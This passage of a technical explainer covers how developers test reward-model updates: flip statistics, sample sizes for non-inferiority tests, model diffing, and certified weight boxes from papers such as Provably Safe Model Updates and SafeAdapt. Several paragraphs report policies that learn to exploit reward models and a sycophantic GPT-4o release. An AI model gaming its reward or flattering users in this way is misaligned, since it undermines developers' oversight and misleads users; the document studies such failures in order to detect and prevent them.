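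Pairs that differ in only one quality show more directly what the scores depend on. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the better answer of a pair to neutralize its formatting, length or tone while keeping the content, then checks whether it still scores higher than the worse answer. If the margin falls from 0.8 to −0.1, the ranking depended on style. *RewardExplainer* (2026) edits both answers, adding a behavior to the lower-scoring one and removing it from the higher-scoring one. If both edits change the scores in the expected direction, the reward model probably responds to that behavior.

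Developers can run a regression test by scoring the edited answers with both versions of the reward model. Suppose a friendly opening sentence added 0.1 to an answer's score before the update and adds 0.6 now, while the overall scale of scores is unchanged. If the update was meant to teach brevity, this increase is a side effect. It could reverse rankings in which the worse answer is friendlier and the better one used to lead by less than 0.5.

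Even a careful set of test pairs can't replace checking a policy trained with the new reward model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), the researchers collected examples of how a policy exploited their reward model and added about 15,000 corrective pairs to the roughly 30,000 in its training data. The old and new reward models had similar average accuracy on the test set, but a policy trained with the new one still learned to exploit it, mostly in different ways. The policy's reward kept rising while its score on MindEval, a separate evaluation, rose and then fell.

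*R-Align* (2026) reports a similar contrast between two reward models with comparable benchmark results. A policy trained with one kept improving, while a policy trained with the other collapsed on general tasks, science, programming and instruction following. To reduce the work of checking a policy, developers can use the short comparison runs described earlier and judge the results with human labels or a separate reward model.

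### How many test items are enough

Some flips occur even when an update does no harm, so developers need a way to distinguish damage from noise. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided McNemar's test, which considers only the items on which the two versions disagree. If the true accuracy hasn't changed, each disagreement is equally likely to be a positive or a negative flip. If 1,000 pairs produce 80 negative flips and 60 positive ones, measured accuracy drops by two percentage points. With no true change, at least 80 of the 140 flips would be negative about 5.4% of the time, so this drop is just short of significant at the usual 5% level. With enough data, the test can detect drops as small as 0.3 percentage points.

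Comparing the versions item by item is more efficient than comparing their overall accuracies as if they came from different test sets. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a median efficiency gain of a factor of 2.15 across 40 pairs of models.

However, failing to find a drop doesn't establish that there was none, because a small test may miss it. A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The developers state in advance the largest loss they will accept, m, and the update passes only if the data rule out a loss that large. Each item contributes −1 to the change in accuracy if it is a negative flip, +1 if it is a positive flip and 0 otherwise. If a share d of the items flips in either direction and there is no true change, the average over n items has a standard error of √(d/n). For a 5% risk of wrongly passing an update that loses m, and an 80% chance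 of passing a harmless one, m has to be 1.645 + 0.842 standard errors. Solving for n gives

n = d × (2.487/m)².

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, applies this formula to models whose weights take up less memory than the original's. On MMLU, a typical compressed model disagreed with the original on 14% of items. With d at 0.14, the formula gives these sizes:

| Largest acceptable loss | Items needed |
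|---|---|
| 5 points | 347 |
| 3 points | 962 |
| 2 points | 2,164 |
| 1 point | 8,656 |

Singh presents the formula as a test of equivalence in both directions, but the table's figures are right only for ruling out a loss. Testing equivalence with a one-point margin would require about 12,000 items for an 80% chance of passing. The table also assumes that the update has no true effect. If the update actually lowers the score by half a point, ruling out a one-point loss takes about 34,600 items, because the test has to distinguish a half-point loss from a one-point loss.

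When the number of items is fixed, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) suggests calculating the smallest difference the test can detect before deciding whether to run it. The same reasoning applies to non-inferiority tests. With 14% disagreement, the 1,865 prompts in RewardBench 2 are enough for a margin of about 2.2 points. They would have supported a much stricter margin than the five points Fein and colleagues chose for their bias edits.

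A tight margin on accuracy doesn't limit negative flips, because positive flips can offset them. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. Accuracy was the same in 145, but in 128 of those the two models got different items right. In the most extreme case, 17% of the items went from right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right. Developers who want to cap negative flips therefore have to test the negative flip rate directly.

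For behavior that should never fail, a test with no failures only sets an upper limit on the failure rate. A model that fails 1% of the time still has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of passing 300 independent trials in a row. So after 300 trials with no failures, the highest failure rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence is about 1%. In general, this limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials. If a concept has only 30 test pairs, the model could have a failure rate of almost 10% on that concept and still pass them all. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no failures.

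Those trials have to be independent, but edited versions of one answer are correlated. If 8,656 pairs come in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they carry as much information as 2,885 independent pairs. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) provides sample-size formulas for grouped data, and *evalci* (2026), a software library, accounts for the correlation by resampling whole groups.

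Testing many concepts separately makes false alarms more likely. If developers run 50 independent tests for a drop, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. *evalci* offers two corrections. Holm's method limits the chance of any false alarm by requiring the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/50 = 0.001, the next below 0.05/49, and so on. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of alarms that are false. It raises more alarms than Holm's method and misses fewer real drops. A test at the 0.001 level needs about 2.5 times as many items as one at the 0.05 level to have the same 80% chance of detecting the same drop.

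If an update must pass all 50 non-inferiority tests, no correction for multiple comparisons is needed to keep out a harmful one, since a single failure blocks it. But a harmless update with an 80% chance of passing each test would almost never pass them all. Raising its overall chance to 80% would take about 25,000 pairs per concept at a one-point margin. Few developers could afford to collect that many pairs, so they would have to reserve tight margins for the most important concepts and accept wider ones for the rest.

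### Searching for differences nobody listed

The main objection to regression tests is that they cover only what someone thought to test. OpenAI's launch tests for the sycophantic version of GPT-4o did not measure sycophancy, so more data would not have helped catch the problem. Model diffing is meant to address this by searching for differences between two versions of a model without a list of what to look for.

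*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods that need only the models' answers. Both start with each model version's answers to 1,000 prompts written by real users. In the simpler method, a language model describes how the two answers to each prompt differ, an algorithm groups similar descriptions, and a language model summarizes each group as a claim, such as that one version uses more tables. The other method feeds all the answers through a separate model and looks for internal features that are active more often for one version. The researchers then used a language model to check the claims on 500 new prompts.

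The methods found undocumented changes between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. Text searches confirmed both increases. In a second test, on a model trained on risky financial advice, both methods detected the harmful advice even though it appeared in responses to only 3.4% of the new prompts.

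Researchers had trained a third model to assume that the user is a woman, but both methods missed this. They instead reported side effects of the training, such as shorter answers. The answers never stated the assumption explicitly, and few of the prompts could have revealed it. Methods that compare the models' internal representations might find such a difference. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) makes this comparison even between models with different designs, but its method requires access to the weights, which outside testers usually lack.

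Developers could check an updated reward model for unintended changes without collecting new labels. They would score a large collection of answer pairs with the old and new versions, select the pairs whose ranking changed, and have a language model describe what the newly preferred answers have in common. People would then decide whether each pattern was intended and add tests for the ones that weren't. The collection should include pairs from specialized areas such as medicine, because a general sample may contain too few of them to reveal a pattern.

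Rare changes would still be easy to miss. A behavior that occurs in 0.1% of answers has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 1,000, and one or two examples are not enough to form a group. Kempf and colleagues caution that these methods are not ready for use as safety audits on their own. Apart from the two planted behaviors, they could not tell how many differences the search had missed.

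## Updates with a mathematical guarantee on earlier behavior

A regression test can reveal damage only after an update exists, and developers have to repeat it for every new version. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) instead first calculates how far each weight can move without violating a requirement on earlier data, then keeps every later update within those limits. The paper doesn't test the method on a reward model, but one of its experiments uses a hate-speech classifier with nearly the same structure.

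### Safe updates and locally invariant domains

Let φ be a model's error on one test item, for example 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. An update method is safe at level δ if, whatever new data it receives, the updated model's average φ on the old task is at most δ. With this 0-or-1 score and a δ of 0.1, the updated model must still get at least 90% of the old task right, even if someone chose the new data to cause harm.

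This definition does not require the model to learn the new task, so a method that never changes the weights is safe. However, no method can be safe if the original model fails the requirement, because the new dataset might be empty.

A locally invariant domain is a connected region of weight settings that contains the current weights and in which every setting meets the requirement. Developers who find such a region can train however they like, as long as they move the resulting weights back into it. A larger region leaves more room to learn something new.

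### Boxes and interval bounds

Searching for the largest region of any shape is intractable, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a box, which gives each weight its own lower and upper limit. For example, the reward head in the earlier forgetting example had a weight of 1.0 on accuracy and 0.2 on warmth, and the better answer in an old pair had 0.5 more accuracy and 1.0 less warmth. If the box allows accuracy weights from 0.9 to 1.1 and warmth weights from 0 to 0.4, the old pair's lowest possible margin is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.05, so every setting in the box ranks the pair correctly.

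Training on the new pair raised the warmth weight to 0.65, which reversed the old ranking. Clipping sets any weight outside its limits to the nearest limit, so it lowers the warmth weight to 0.4. This restores the old ranking, with a margin of 0.1. The new pair's margin is 0.4, up from 0.2 before training but below the 0.65 it would have been without clipping.

In a network with several layers, uncertainty about one layer's weights makes the next layer's inputs uncertain too. Interval bound propagation tracks a range for every number in the network. If an input of 1 is multiplied by a weight between 0.5 and 1.5, the result is between 0.5 and 1.5. For an activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU, applying the function to each end of the range gives the new range. ReLU leaves this one unchanged. If the next weight is between −1 and 2, the result is between −1.5 and 3, the smallest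 and largest products of the endpoints.

For speed, the method works with midpoints and half-widths. For two ranges with midpoints m₁ and m₂ and half-widths r₁ and r₂, it bounds the product by

m₁m₂ ± (|m₁|r₂ + r₁|m₂| + r₁r₂).

In the example, this gives a range of −2 to 3, which is slightly too wide but still contains every possible value. The whole calculation takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally.

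The method ends with a range of possible scores for each class. It certifies a test item only if the lowest score for the right class is above the highest score for every other class. The share of certified items is a lower limit on the accuracy of every model in the box. This limit is often lower than the accuracy of the worst model in the box, partly because different items may fail at different corners. If one item fails only when a weight is above 0.5 and another fails only when the same weight is below −0.5, the method certifies neither, although no single model gets both wrong.

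### Enlarging the box

To find a large box, the method adjusts the limits to increase

size of box + λ (δ − worst-case error),

where the worst-case error is the average of φ's upper bounds over the test items. The multiplier λ rises while the error exceeds δ, which makes it more worthwhile to shrink the box, and falls again once the error is within the limit. Accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so this search uses the probability of the right answer instead. The final certificate uses actual accuracy.

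The largest box is not necessarily the most useful. In a test on two tasks, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that allowed the best performance on the second task came early in the search. The search seems to have enlarged the box by widening the limits on unimportant weights while keeping the weights needed for the second task nearly fixed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save boxes during the search, certify each one, and later choose the box that best suits the new task. If there are several earlier tasks, they clip the weights to the overlap of those tasks' boxes.

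### The correction for a finite sample

The interval calculation covers only the items that went into it. To extend the guarantee to the distribution that they came from, the method uses Hoeffding's inequality. For errors between 0 and 1, N independent test items and a confidence of 1 − β, the measured error has to satisfy

measured error ≤ δ − √(log(1/β) / (2N)).

With 1,000 items and 95% confidence, the correction is √(log 20 / 2,000) = 0.039, or 3.9 percentage points. To guarantee a true error of at most 10%, the measured worst-case error must be no higher than 6.1%. The correction shrinks to 1.2 points with 10,000 items and grows to 8.7 points with 200.

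One such calculation covers every model in the box, because each item's worst-case error is at least as high as its error under any of those models. But the developers have to fix the box before they see the items used to certify it. *Human-Centered Learning Mechanics* (2026) similarly notes that a related certificate becomes invalid if developers choose the model after seeing the test data, unless a further bound covers that choice.

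The derivation in *Provably Safe Model Updates* assumes held-out items, but the paper's pseudocode computes the box from the model's training data. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, their certificates hold for the training data but not necessarily for new examples. Developers could avoid this by using one set of items to search for boxes and another to certify them.

Choosing among several boxes also requires a larger correction. The settings for the text experiments imply up to 35 saved boxes per search. For all 35 certificates to hold at once with 95% confidence, each needs β = 0.05/35, which raises the correction for 1,000 fresh items from 3.9 to 5.7 points.

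The same problem arises when developers issue a new certificate for each update. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) handles it by giving certificate number t a share of 6/(π²t²) of the total allowed failure probability. The shares never add up to more than 1, however many certificates are issued. With a total failure probability of 5% and 1,000 fresh items for each certificate, Hoeffding's correction is 4.2 percentage points for the first certificate and 6.4 for the tenth.

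### How much room the certificates left for new learning

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ran four sets of experiments:

| Experiment | Old task | New tasks | What they trained after the first task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-MNIST | Two handwritten digits | Four more pairs of digits | A whole small network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer |
| Split-CIFAR10 | Photos of one kind of animal and one kind of vehicle | Further pairs of this kind | Only the classifier on top of a ResNet18 image network |
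| Hate speech | Comments from the Jigsaw dataset | Five other hate-speech datasets | One linear layer on frozen text representations |
| Sentiment | English text | Text in other languages | One linear layer on frozen text representations |

The certified and actual accuracies appear only in graphs, without stated values. On Split-MNIST, the method's average accuracy was competitive with that of methods without a guarantee, such as elastic weight consolidation. All the methods did well when the model was given the pair of digits each image belonged to. Without that information, average accuracy fell as tasks accumulated.

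An earlier method shows more clearly how far a certificate can be from actual performance. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (2022) introduced InterContiNet, which starts with a large box and shrinks it until enough training examples are certified. On a first task with images of clothing, the model reached 95.3% accuracy. A strict setting guaranteed that accuracy would never fall below 90.5%. A loose setting guaranteed only about 4.8%, but actual accuracy stayed above 90% through all later tasks. A low certificate is therefore weak evidence that an update did harm, since it means only that the method can't rule harm out.

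An ordinary certified box severely limited new learning in one Split-MNIST test, where the model had to distinguish all the digits seen so far. The model classified only 20% of the second pair's digits correctly. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues then used a "lookahead buffer", a small sample of data from the next task, to identify the weights important for that task. They gave these weights room to change and froze most of the others. Accuracy on the new digits rose to 73% when they froze 82.5% of the weights, but fell to 5–7% when they froze 95%. Without data from the next task, the best result was 39%.

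This is encouraging for reward models because developers who add a concept usually have its preference pairs before the update. They could use some of those pairs to choose the shape of the box, and the guarantee would still depend only on the old data.

The hate-speech experiment has the setup closest to a reward model. The researchers used one of five existing text models to turn each comment into a list of numbers, then trained a linear layer, which corresponds to the reward head, to label the comment as hateful or not. They certified a box for that layer on Jigsaw, then trained the layer on each of the other datasets, clipping its weights to the box.

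The certificates guaranteed nontrivial accuracy on Jigsaw in every case, and often substantial accuracy. Accuracy on the new datasets ranged from slightly below the baseline to above it. However, the graphs compare all five text models with a single baseline that used one of them, M2-BERT. A certified classifier could beat that baseline because its text model was better, even if the box had restricted its learning. The sentiment experiment has a similar problem, since its baseline used only the text model Voyage-3. A fair test of how much the box reduces accuracy would compare each text model's classifier trained with and without it.

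The accuracy measure also affects the size of the correction. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used macro-accuracy, which gives hateful and ordinary comments equal weight however many there are of each. If 100 of 1,000 test comments are hateful, those 100 determine half the score, and the correction grows from 3.9 to 6.5 points. The correction would also grow if a developer gave a rare concept, such as refusals, the same weight as a common one.

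The interval calculation would also have to change for a reward model. A classifier has separate weights for each class in its last layer, but a reward model scores both answers in a pair with the same weights. In the two-feature example, suppose the better answer has an accuracy of 2.0 and no warmth, and the worse one has an accuracy of 1.5 and a warmth of 1.0. If the two score ranges are calculated separately, the better answer's is 1.8 to 2.2 and the worse one's is 1.35 to 2.05. These ranges overlap, so the pair would fail certification, although the true margin is always at least 0.05. Developers should therefore calculate the range of the margin directly.

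Even then, a box has to limit each weight separately. In the example, raising the accuracy weight by 0.4 and the warmth weight by 0.2 leaves the old margin unchanged, but the accuracy increase falls outside the box. A null-space edit would allow both changes. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues mention slanted regions called zonotopes, which can link the limits on different weights, but their experiments used boxes.

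### SafeAdapt and guarantees for policies

In reinforcement learning, changing a policy also changes the situations it encounters, so a certificate based on the old policy's experience may not cover the new one. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) avoids this problem by requiring safe behavior in every situation where an unsafe action is possible. The method requires a rule that labels each action as safe or unsafe, but not a full model of how the environment works.

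The method computes a box in which the policy's most probable action is always safe. Its search uses a smoother condition, which requires the safe actions' total probability to exceed M/(1 + M), where M is the number of safe actions. With two safe actions, the threshold is 2/3, so at least one safe action has a probability above 1/3 and the unsafe actions together have less than 1/3. With a lower total, the most probable action can be unsafe. For example, if the two safe actions have probabilities of 0.38 and 0.23, their total is 0.61, but a single unsafe action with the remaining 0.39 is the most probable.

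Anisimov and colleagues tested this in two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, an agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. In Poisoned Apple, it has to collect the safe apples and avoid the poisoned ones. After the agent learned one layout, the researchers moved the holes or apples and trained it again. "Critical states" in the table are states where at least one action is unsafe.

| Environment | Method | Old task: critical states handled safely | Old task: safe episodes | Old task: reward | New task: reward |
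|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 4×4 | No protection | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, 8×8 | No protection | 49% | 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | Elastic weight consolidation | 79% | 12% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Poisoned Apple, 5×5 | No protection | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
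| | Elastic weight consolidation | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The unprotected agent on the 4×4 lake shows why a guarantee on an average may not be enough. It acted safely in 88% of the critical states but completed only 10% of its episodes safely, because one wrong move on its usual route was enough to end an episode in a hole.

SafeAdapt performed worse on the new task only in the 8×8 lake, where the average reward was 0.88 instead of 1.00. An agent there either reaches the goal or doesn't, so with about ten runs the difference is roughly one failure.

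SafeAdapt's guarantee covered safety but not performance. In Poisoned Apple, the original policy earned a reward of 1.96 on the old task. After the update, the SafeAdapt policy and the unprotected policy both earned 0.91, less than half as much.

### Limits of the guarantee for reward models

The bounds become looser as networks get deeper and wider. Changes to early layers pass through all the later ones, so to keep the final range narrow, the method may have to keep the early weights almost unchanged. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the last layers to have most of the freedom to change. Training only those layers, as in the hate-speech experiment, avoids most of the problem. This approach would suit a reward model whose backbone already represents the new concept, since a new reward head can't use information that its input lacks.

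*InTAct* (2025) addresses loose bounds differently, by recording the range of each neuron's activations on earlier tasks and preserving the network's response within those ranges, layer by layer. Predictions stay the same as long as activations remain in those ranges, so the guarantee may not cover an unusual input.

A replay buffer gives the weights more room to change. When accuracy on the new task is too low, the method uses stored examples of the old tasks to compute another certified box around the current weights, and training continues inside it. On Split-MNIST, a buffer of 15,000 examples improved accuracy considerably, and the method outperformed A-GEM in the hardest version. But each new box used only 200 examples per old task, which requires a correction of 8.7 points. The method could also recompute the box up to seven times per task, and seven simultaneous guarantees with fresh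 examples would require a correction of 11.1 points.

A certified error rate is an average, so it can be low even when the reward model has lost a whole concept. The framework allows a separate limit for each earlier task, so developers could treat each concept as its own task and certify it with its own pairs. They could also limit negative flips directly by defining φ as 1 for a negative flip and 0 otherwise. To protect margins, they could count a pair as a failure when its margin falls below half its old value. These additional requirements would shrink the box and need more data.

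The guarantee also assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the test items. A policy in training breaks this assumption because it learns to write answers that score highly. Suppose 1% of its answers have a flaw that makes the updated reward model score them above every good answer. Only about 2% of random pairs include such an answer, so a certificate that limits ranking errors to 5% can still hold. But if the policy writes 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, it will choose a flawed one about 63% of the time.

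The certificate also doesn't cover other parts of the reward. If developers add a concept as a second scorer, the old reward model's certificate stays valid no matter how much the combined reward changes.

Developers could instead certify the policy. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that their method works with any training algorithm, including DPO and PPO, because it only adds a clipping step. They suggest that the publisher of an open model could use it to let others fine-tune the model without losing its safety training, though only if those others clip their updates. A chatbot would be much harder to certify than the agents in SafeAdapt. Anisimov and colleagues could list every critical state in a small grid, and their guarantee assumes that the agent always takes its most probable action. A chatbot faces an unlimited range of prompts and usually samples its words at random,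 so it could still give an unsafe answer even if its most probable answer were safe.
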